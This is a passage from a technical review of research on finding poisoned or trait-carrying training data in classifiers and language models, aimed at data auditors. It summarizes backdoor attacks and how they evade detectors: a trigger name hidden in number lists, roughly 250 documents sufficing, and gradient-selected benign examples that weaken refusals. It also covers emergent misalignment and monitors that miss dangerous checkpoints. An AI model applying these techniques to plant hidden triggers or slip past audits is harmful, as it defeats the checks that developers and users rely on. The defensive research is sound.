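In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry used a shared direction to detect backdoors in image classifiers. Their method, called spectral signatures, uses representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each image:

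1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the leading right singular vector of these centered representations, and score each image by its squared length along that vector.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images and train again. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

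Dividing an image's score by the sum of the scores in its class gives the image's leverage, so spectral signatures is a leverage score computed from representations instead of gradients. It works when the network represents the trigger strongly, because the images labeled as one class then form two groups, with and without the trigger, and the line between the groups' averages can become the leading direction.

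Later defenses clustered the representations or used robust statistics to keep poisoned examples from distorting the estimate of normal variation. According to Li and colleagues, attackers adapted by making poisoned representations resemble clean ones while preserving the backdoor. An attack can therefore succeed without the poisoned examples forming a visible group in representation space. Their gradients must still combine to produce the backdoor, but no single example or direction has to stand out.

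Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyze a linear regression in which the poisoned examples share a direction by construction. The clean inputs are random noise. A fraction θ of the n examples are poisoned, which adds the same vector αv to each of their inputs and flips their labels. With examples as rows, poisoning changes the input matrix by

α√(θn) · uvᵀ,

where v and u are unit vectors and u is nonzero only for the poisoned examples. This change has a single direction, v, in which every poisoned example has a leverage of 1/(θn) and every clean one has none. As the dataset grows, the part of the fitted coefficients that doesn't average out points along v. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the trigger's average effect on the output is proportional to α²θ/(1 + α²θ).

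Granziol and Flynn argue that a small trigger in a small fraction of the data does not create a direction of high curvature in parameter space, although earlier researchers argued that poison does. In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, and slightly altering a few of them barely changes its largest eigenvalues. When they tested logistic regression on handwritten digits, poisoning increased the largest curvature with respect to the weights only marginally, but it greatly increased the curvature with respect to the input pixels. The top curvature direction in parameter space is therefore a poor place to look for this kind of poison. The input curvature may reveal the trigger, and the auditor could then search the training data for examples that contain it.

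### How strong the shared direction must be

Suppose the clean gradients, projected to p dimensions, have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A fraction ε of the examples are poisoned, and their gradients have the same spread, but their average is s units from the clean average. The variance of the whole dataset is then 1 + ε(1 − ε)s² along the line between the two averages and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

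With unlimited data, this line would always be the leading direction. In a finite dataset, chance alone produces directions with a variance of up to about (1 + √(p/n))², which is 1.73 for 10,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions. Random matrix theory gives the point at which the poisoned direction separates from this noise in large datasets, known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold:

ε(1 − ε)s² > √(p/n).

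Just above the threshold, the leading direction is still almost unrelated to the true line. The table also gives the shift needed to bring the two within 45 degrees of each other.

| Poisoned share of 10,000 examples | Shift at the threshold | Shift for an angle of 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 17.8 | 22.4 |

Finding the line along which poisoning shifts the gradients is the hard part. With 1% of the data poisoned and a shift of 5.7, a poisoned gradient lies on average 5.7 standard deviations from the clean average along that line, farther than almost any clean gradient. Its overall distance from the average barely helps to identify it, because a clean gradient's squared distance is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45, and the shift adds only 32.

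When poison is very rare, the simpler method of sorting examples by their distance from the average would, by this calculation, find it before sorting by the leading direction would. With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, the shift of 17.8 adds 316 to a poisoned example's squared distance, seven times the standard deviation of that squared distance. Real gradients vary much more in length than in this calculation, so the advantage may disappear in practice, but it is another reason to use gradient length as a baseline.

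A known bad output also makes the search easier, because its gradient gives a direction to test without any decomposition. If that gradient pointed exactly along the poisoned direction, a shift of 5 would be enough to rank most of the poisoned examples above all 10,000 clean ones, even if only ten examples were poisoned.

Projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Going from 1,000 dimensions to 250 halves the right side of the inequality, but a random projection also cuts the squared shift to a quarter of its size relative to the noise. In real data, ordinary features such as answer format also create strong directions. The poisoned direction could separate from the noise but rank fortieth, and an auditor who reads only the first ten would miss it. It may also mix with other directions whose eigenvalues are close to its own.

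In Granziol and Flynn's linear model, the quantity α²θ determines how well the attack works and, almost exactly, how visible it is in the inputs. With ten times as many examples as input dimensions, the poisoned direction separates from the noise when α²θ reaches about 0.32. At that point, the trigger has about a quarter of its maximum effect. A weaker attack could therefore have some effect without producing a detectable direction.

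### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly depended on how much clean data the models trained on. Their main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the models produce gibberish, so more complex behavior may need more documents.

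For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the shift needed for detection grows with the fourth root of the dataset's size. With 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 projected dimensions, the required shift is 3.6 for a dataset of 10,000 documents, 11.2 for a million and 35.6 for 100 million. If the attack remains equally effective as clean data is added, it becomes harder to find. Searching the leading directions therefore makes more sense for a fine-tuning set than for a pretraining corpus.

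An auditor can partly avoid this by analyzing the data in smaller groups, as the spectral signatures method does with classes. If all 250 documents came from one website that supplied 10,000 documents, analyzing that website separately would require a shift of only 3.6. If the attacker had spread them across many sources, grouping by source would help much less.

In the linear model, adding clean data lowers the fraction θ and weakens the attack, so the linear model doesn't predict that a fixed number of poisoned documents will keep working. One likely reason for the difference is that the linear model's clean inputs vary along the trigger direction, so each one helps determine the coefficient there. If a trigger phrase appears in no clean document, adding clean documents does little to constrain a language model's response to it.

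### Poison in weakly curved directions

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, also find that poison has the most effect where clean data constrains the model least. They study damage to a language model's general quality and not backdoors. In a smooth model trained to its optimum, a small poisoned fraction ε moves the parameters by about

−εH⁻¹g,

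where H is the Hessian and g is the average poisoned gradient minus the average clean gradient. Because of the inverse Hessian, the same difference in gradients moves the parameters 100 times as far where the curvature is 0.01 as where it is 1.

Real training stops before the parameters have moved that far along the flattest directions. The theory accounts for this with a continuous version of the earlier calculation for repeated pushes. If the theory is right, an auditor should use net displacement and contribution to look at where the parameters ended up, as well as looking at the directions with the largest gradients or highest curvature.

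Halder and colleagues developed the theory to explain their own experiments. They trained language models with different amounts of poison, ε, and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cεᵃ, where a was not a whole number. They proved that smooth models generally give an exponent of 2, so 100 times less poison does 10,000 times less damage.

They solved a simplified regression, in which each example affects only one coordinate, to see how smaller exponents could arise. Some clean examples have extreme values, and the training procedure limits how much any one example counts. With only a few clean examples per coordinate, a single poisoned example can control the coordinate it affects, and the damage grows with the number of coordinates affected. With many clean examples per coordinate, the poison is diluted everywhere, and the damage grows with the square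 of the diluted effect.

With the best choice of limit, the damage scales with the amount of poison raised to the power q/(q + 2) when data is scarce and 2 − 2/q when it is ample. A larger q means fewer extreme values. At q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so a hundredfold reduction in poison reduces the damage only tenfold when data is scarce and a hundredfold when it is ample.

Searching the leading directions is poorly suited to the scarce case. Each poisoned example has high leverage on its own coordinate, but few examples share a coordinate, so they needn't form a strong common direction. Ridge leverage might do better because it counts many directions at once. The connection to language models is still a hypothesis. It relies on an assumption about how common nearly flat directions are, for which Halder and colleagues found numerical support in a model with 168 million parameters.

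### Do poisoned examples outrank clean ones?

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested influence scores on nine models they had fine-tuned to summarize documents. They altered some of the training summaries by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or introducing a demographic bias. These attacks had no trigger, so the altered behavior appeared on ordinary documents.

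They used DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, to estimate each example's influence on the loss for 1,000 clean documents. They then ranked the examples by the absolute value of their influence. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth of the ranking contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. The top tenth contained 53% to 69%, while a perfect ranking would have put all of them there.

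This is much better than chance, but more than half of the examples in the top fifth were still clean. To separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, Thota and Nilizadeh ran automatic checks for the four kinds of alteration. They report detecting 84% to 94% of the poisoned examples after this step. The checks can only discard examples from the top fifth, so these figures presumably leave out poisoned examples outside it. The checks also require the auditor to know what kinds of misbehavior to look for, and direction scores are meant to work without that knowledge.

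*f-INE* describes an experiment with less poison. The researchers added 50 slanted instructions and answers about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to LIMA, a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave more negative answers to test questions about both topics. To score a training example, they measured at 100 checkpoints how well the test question's gradient aligned with a batch that included the example and with a batch that didn't. The score reflects how easily a statistical test can tell the two sets of values apart.

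For the Biden questions, the top 20% of this ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples. The top 20% contained 44% with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, and would contain about 20% with a random ranking. One subtly slanted story scored 2.64 with the new method and 0.04 with LESS. Its gradient aligned strongly with the test question at only some checkpoints, and LESS lost this signal by averaging over checkpoints. This is another reason to look at an example's contribution at each checkpoint as well as the sum.

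Three experiments compared different scores on the same altered data. The one with mislabeled digits tested random errors and not a deliberate attack.

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered summaries | Poisoned behavior removed by unlearning | DataInf with checks 85.3%, TracIn 68.0% |
| Slanted answers about Biden | Poisoned examples in the top 20% | *f-INE* over 60%, LESS 44% |
| Digits with 20% of labels wrong | Recall of wrong labels | *f-INE* and TracIn about equal, influence functions 3.8% behind, TRAK 13.9% behind |

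TracIn did as well as any method on the mislabeled digits but worse than DataInf on the summaries, so no single score is clearly best. The summarization experiment compared whole procedures, so DataInf's advantage there may not come from the influence scores alone. None of the three experiments included a spectral score.

Li and colleagues' TraceGuard filters image-text data before training, without using the trained model's gradients. It looks for patterns across the dataset, such as an unusual phrase that recurs in many captions, or images that resemble one another but have unrelated captions. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the strongest competing filter.

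Li and colleagues also estimated how much each example's gradient would reinforce the association the poison taught, to see whether these patterns reflect training influence. For an attack called BadCLIP, the best of TraceGuard's six features had a rank correlation of 0.76 with this estimate. For a text-guided attack, no feature's correlation exceeded 0.26, yet removing the examples TraceGuard selected stopped the attack almost completely. A method can therefore find the right group of examples without ranking them by their individual influence.

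### Does removing the flagged examples remove the behavior?

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who retrained models after removing different sets of examples. The table gives the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the model did what the attacker wanted), averaged over three training seeds.

| Examples removed | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Text-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
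| None | 67.2% | 88.7% | 34.4% |
| A random set of the same size | 57.5% | 88.8% | 28.4% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| All poisoned examples | 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.3% |

Removing the same amount of data at random made little difference, so the effect came from which examples the filter removed. In these tests, the filter found at least 99% of the poisoned examples.

Removing most of the poisoned examples doesn't always stop an attack. For an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples. In a control experiment with one seed, removing only those examples lowered the attack's success rate from 81.2% to 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned examples lowered it to 1.6%. For another attack, TokenSwap, TraceGuard found 92%, and removing those examples lowered the success rate from 76.8% to 6.5%.

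This fits the finding that a roughly fixed number of documents can be enough to poison a model. If a dataset contains 3,000 poisoned documents and the auditor removes 90%, 300 remain, which is more than the 250 that worked in pretraining. The number left behind may therefore matter more than the percentage found. By this standard, the influence rankings are weak. Removing the top-ranked fifth of the summarization data would leave 14% to 29% of the poison, and removing the top fifth of the *f-INE* ranking would leave up to 20 of the 50 Biden examples. The main *f-INE* experiments don't include retraining without the flagged examples, so they don't show whether the remaining ones would sustain the effect.

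Thota and Nilizadeh report that retraining without the flagged examples removed 100% of the poisoned behavior. They present this as an upper bound, and it is surprising if some poisoned examples were still in the data. Their main method starts from the poisoned model and takes training steps that raise the loss on the flagged examples. This removed 85.3% of the behavior on average and took 14 minutes, compared with 18 for retraining, so an auditor working with models of this size would save little time by avoiding retraining.

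Removing poisoned examples can also harm performance on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples for two attacks on models that answer questions about images. The attacks' success rates fell to 0.2%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from about 90% to 70%. Poisoned examples can contain useful training material as well as the attacker's signal. A deletion test should therefore measure ordinary performance too, but a drop doesn't prove that the method removed the wrong examples.

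A ranking always puts some examples at the top, even when none are poisoned. On clean datasets, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. In tests on resampled data, it removed 10% of each dataset but missed all the BadCLIP++ poison at four poisoning rates below 5%. The low rates alone can't explain this failure, because TraceGuard found all the poison in the main test of the same attack, where only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned.

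Detection is even harder when attackers know the defense. In the summarization experiments, an attack designed to weaken the influence ranking reduced recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. Li and colleagues also adapted attacks to evade TraceGuard. One version of BadCLIP++ evaded detection almost completely, but its success rate without any defense also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. A version of the text-guided attack reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 12.7% without becoming weaker.

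### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which an attack needs clean examples to work, unlike the cases so far, in which clean examples diluted the behavior that the poisoned ones caused. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, in reply to prompts with the name Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on this data, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when unrelated questions mentioned Michael, and never when they mentioned other names.

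Longer training didn't explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German answers. In a training set of fixed size, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and disappeared when all of it was. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with visible traits. When they used old-fashioned bird names as the poison, adding clean examples raised the rate at which Qwen adopted a 19th-century persona from 8% to 72%. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labeled digits raised the error rate caused by a trigger from 10% to 61%.

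They explain this with a ridge regression that has one input for the task and another for the trigger. In the poisoned data, the two always occur together, and the penalty favors attributing the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task show the model that the task alone doesn't call for the trait, so the trigger gets the credit. In an ordinary conversation that mentions the trigger, the model shows a fraction

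L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

of the trait. Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the strength of the penalty on the task and on the trigger.

Differentiating L with respect to nₚ and n꜀ gives the influence of a single poisoned example and a single clean one, respectively. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples, perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1), and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

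| Clean examples | Share of the trait shown | Influence of one clean example, relative to one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 23 times as large |
| 5,000 | 63% | about equal |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1/400 as large |

When poisoned examples outnumber the matching clean ones, each of those clean examples has more influence on the backdoor than a poisoned example does, so an accurate influence ranking would put the clean examples at the top. This follows from the regression, but nobody appears to have measured it in a real model.

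A successful deletion test therefore doesn't prove that the deleted examples were poisoned. Removing either the 100,000 ordinary lists or the 5,000 poisoned ones would eliminate the German answers. Training a model only on the suspicious examples is also an unreliable test, because that model may behave normally. An auditor can search for directions within one part of the data, but should compute the gradients on the model trained on all of it, and keep the rest of the data when retraining.

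Clean data doesn't always strengthen the poison's effect. It made little difference in the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues, and it weakened the poison in other experiments that Clarke and colleagues cite. It strengthened the effect most when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the trigger. Replacing all the ordinary number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero.

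Reading the highest-scoring examples may not help either, since the poisoned lists look like any other lists of numbers. The auditor would have to notice that the prompts all contain the same name. The effect depended on the names, since removing them from the training data eliminated it in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tested.

The optimizer also mattered. In the German experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the backdoor appeared with AdamW but never with plain SGD. A contribution score based on SGD would therefore model a training process in which this attack doesn't work.

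## Can direction scores explain where unwanted behavior came from?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehavior after narrow training emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

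In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. A "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of a student's answer: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Clarke and colleagues combined this effect with a trigger in the German-speaking models they trained on number lists.

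A developer could cause either problem by accident. A content filter might catch insecure code, but it would not flag a list of numbers.

### Does the behavior lie along one direction?

Some of the evidence comes from very small changes to a model's weights. In the smallest version of LoRA, a rank-one adapter, training adds a matrix baᵀ to a layer's weights, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, this matrix changes the layer's output by (a·x)b, so the output always moves along b, by an amount that depends on the input.

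According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that one rank-one adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment. *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* adds that steering vectors taken from such adapters can replicate the effect when researchers add them to a model's internal signals as it runs. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that different fine-tuning runs converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. A model can instead learn only the narrow task if training penalizes changes in its output probabilities, but the general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss.

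These results show that moving a model's parameters along one direction can produce the behavior. But ordinary fine-tuning might move them mostly along other directions, or harmless fine-tuning might move them along the same one.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and gave each original model instructions that embodied or contradicted each trait. They took the difference between the average activations (the numbers that a layer computes for a given input) in the two cases as the direction for that trait. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along the seven directions.

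Across 48 fine-tuning runs, the first principal component of these seven measurements explained 78.6% of the variance. Overlap between the trait directions explains some of this concentration but is unlikely to account for all of it, because random shifts of the same size would have exceeded about 54.5% only one time in twenty. Movement along this component mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

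Harmless training also moved the models along this component. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on correct answers to mathematics problems shifted the activations in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The size of the shift predicted misalignment better than its direction did, but not reliably. Two Llama runs moved about equally far along the component, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

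Nghiem and colleagues then trained monitors to predict misalignment from different measurements. They tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from datasets left out of the monitors' training, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait shifts | 1.8% | 2.0% |
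| Main component only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |

A matched experiment led to the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous advice and once with harmless advice. In Llama, the harmless advice caused a shift 72% as large as the dangerous advice did. But the models trained on harmless advice gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous advice.

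So the smaller components carry much of the information that separates dangerous from harmless training, and an auditor who looked only at the leading direction would miss it. The seven-trait monitor also had to learn from labeled examples of dangerous training. When the researchers left out all the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

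### From activation directions to parameter directions

Nearly all the directions above are activation directions, which have a few thousand coordinates, while a direction of parameter change has millions or billions. In the rank-one adapter, b is an activation direction and the whole matrix baᵀ is a parameter direction.

To get from one to the other, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the parameters, for a prompt x. A small parameter change Δ moves the activations by about J(x)Δ. The distance they move along an activation direction u is therefore

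u·J(x)Δ = (J(x)ᵀu)·Δ.

The vector J(x)ᵀu is the parameter direction that corresponds to u for prompt x. An auditor can average it over a set of prompts and score each training example by −gᵢ·J(x)ᵀu, the rate at which an SGD step on the example would move the activations along u. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction but includes the inverse Hessian, which makes it an influence function with J(x)ᵀu in place of the test gradient.

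The choice of prompts can change the result completely. For a single linear layer with output Wx, the parameter direction J(x)ᵀu is the matrix uxᵀ. If the inputs for two prompts are perpendicular, the dot product of their matrices is zero. One activation direction can then correspond to two perpendicular parameter directions, and training along the first moves the activations along u for the first prompt but has no effect on the second. Emergent misalignment requires the change to carry over to unrelated prompts. In line with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts.

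The 78.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that one parameter direction accounts for most of the parameters' movement. Many parameter changes barely affect the chosen layer on the chosen prompts, so trait measurements can't detect them. Testing whether a trait direction is also a dominant direction of parameter change would require computing J(x)ᵀu at several checkpoints and measuring how much of the updates' squared length lies along it.

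### Flagging data by projection

Computing a gradient for every training example is slow, so some methods stay with activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, activation directions for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, and used them to flag training data. As Kowal and colleagues describe it, their score for a training prompt xᵢ with response yᵢ is

u·[a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)],

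where a gives the activations and yᵢ′ is the response that the model would have written itself. A high score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does. An even simpler score uses only u·a(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Kowal and colleagues derived the first score from Concept Influence in three steps. They replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, did the same with the product J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ, and replaced the gradient of the loss with the difference in activations. In the linear layer, that product equals (x·xᵢ) times the identity matrix, so the second step removes information about whether a change learned on the training prompt will carry over to the prompt where the behavior appears.

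The two simpler scores are much faster than Concept Influence, which took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The difference score took 142 seconds and the simplest score took 57. To test all three, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were.

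Concept Influence worked best on every dataset. The projection scores did almost as well when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for opinions and medical advice. The simplest score sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes. The missing connection between prompts would explain this pattern, since a wrong calculation has little in common with a test question about revenge.

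However, the simplest score did best on a set of real conversations with only 2% to 3% toxic content. Training on the 5% of conversations ranked safest by this score gave the same capability score as training on all of them (67) and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

### Which examples cause emergent misalignment?

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the broad misbehavior it causes. They collected harmful answers to non-programming questions from two models, Qwen and Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time with Qwen and 86.5% with Mistral, where chance would give 50%. The connection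 is detectable, but in Qwen it is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

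They also sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each group. Training on the most influential group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the least influential group produced about 20 points less. Misalignment mostly rose with influence across the whole range, so the effect wasn't limited to a few examples. The most influential examples also varied from model to model, and scores worked best on the model used to compute them.

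Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), compared several scores on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. For each score, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. Their activation score was the cosine between the activation shift that fine-tuning caused on the training document and the average shift it caused on questions that bring out the behavior. Another score came from a probe, a classifier trained on activations from artificial examples of the behavior.

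| Score used for removal | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

The activation score left more financial advice in the data than the influence function did, but the model retrained on the remaining data misbehaved half as often. This fits the finding that some bad examples matter more than others, though differences between training runs could also have contributed. The judge, which read each document, did best. Risky financial advice is fairly easy to recognize, and direction scores are most useful when reading the data doesn't reveal the problem.

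Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when none of the examples look harmful. Reddy and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on just 100 harmless examples chosen because their gradients aligned with those of harmful ones. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. A disproportionate number of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points or math questions.

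Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They computed gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, which let them process the whole dataset in about an hour on eight H100 chips. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned most with unsafe responses and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language model did, and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which don't contain the kind of material a content filter is meant to flag.

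### How a hidden trait builds up

In subliminal learning, even a careful reader can't tell which number lists carry the trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored the lists with a preference gap. For a response r to a prompt p, this is

G = log P(r | trait instructions, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instructions, p).

A positive gap means the trait instructions make the model more likely to write that list. Some lists have negative gaps, but if the instructions change the teacher's output probabilities at all, the average gap over its lists must be positive, because the teacher samples from the distribution that the first term measures.

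To track the student's trait, Liu and colleagues combined its log probabilities for a fixed set of answers into one number, c. Its gradient ∇c is a parameter direction, so −∇c·gᵢ is example i's contribution along that direction, before multiplying by the learning rate. They also took a training step on each of 1,000 examples, and the measured change in c closely matched this prediction. They compared each example's change with its preference gap. Finally, they sorted the examples into ten groups by preference gap, trained a student on each group for 200 steps and compared the group's average gap with the total change in c.

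| Model and trait | Correlation for single examples | Correlation for groups after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, love of owls | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Llama, malicious answers | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Llama, love of owls | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The two columns are compatible because averaging reduces noise. Suppose the preference gap has a correlation of only 0.05 with an example's effect, the effects add up, and each of ten sorted groups contains 1,000 examples. The correlation between the groups' average gaps and their average effects would be about 0.84. A ranking that is almost useless for picking out single examples could therefore still be good for comparing large groups.

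The effect on behavior was less consistent. When Liu and colleagues trained students on six sorted groups of 10,000 lists, the groups with larger gaps clearly passed on more of the trait in Qwen, but the groups differed much less in Llama. They also penalized the student during training whenever c left a narrow range. In one setting, this reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, which suggests that movement along this direction helps cause the behavior. But the penalty acts directly on the probabilities of certain answers, so it may also suppress the behavior in ways largely unrelated to how the lists transmit it.

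An auditor has to know the trait in advance to use either the preference gap or c. A search for leading directions wouldn't require this, but nobody appears to have tested whether it would find a subliminal trait.

The training method also matters. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher's instructions act largely like a steering vector, and the student learns that vector from the teacher's outputs. Even random vectors transferred this way, but the transfer failed with plain SGD and was easier with adaptive optimizers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA itself. If that is right, these results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

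### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared changing a training example's weight with changing its content. They studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning data with influence functions and selected 2.5% of the examples from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, counted them twice, or rewrote only their responses. After each change, they retrained the models with the data in the same order.

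Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those expected. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 84.1%. The influential examples are those that were expected to encourage refusal most.

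| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Counted twice | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting the influential examples did less damage than deleting random ones, and counting them twice made the model less safe. Of the changes tested, only rewriting the influential examples to discourage refusal had a much larger effect than making the same change to random examples. Rewriting them to encourage refusal lowered the model's score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 51.6% to 25.2%.

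The difference between deleting and rewriting examples is consistent with regression, where the effect of slightly reweighting an example depends on its residual but the effect of changing its target does not. If the model already predicts a response well, deleting it has little effect, but replacing it with a very different response creates a large new residual. A large rewriting effect therefore shows that changing those examples can introduce new behavior. It doesn't show that the original responses taught the old behavior, and the deletion results give little support for that.

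Luo and colleagues also selected examples by a direction alone. They found an activation direction for unanswerable questions and rewrote the responses in the examples that projected furthest along it. Selecting examples this way worked about as well as selecting them by influence when the new responses answered the questions, but much less well when the new responses abstained. Many of the original responses probably abstained already, so there was little to change. An example can project far along a behavior's direction because it displays the behavior, even if the model has nothing left to learn from it.

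### When no short list explains the behavior

A behavior may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little, so that even a perfect ranking would not produce a useful short list. The main evidence for this is another experiment by Rosser and Lee, who fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents. They picked seven behaviors, including political lean, bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they scored the documents with influence functions, activation scores, probes and a language model, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

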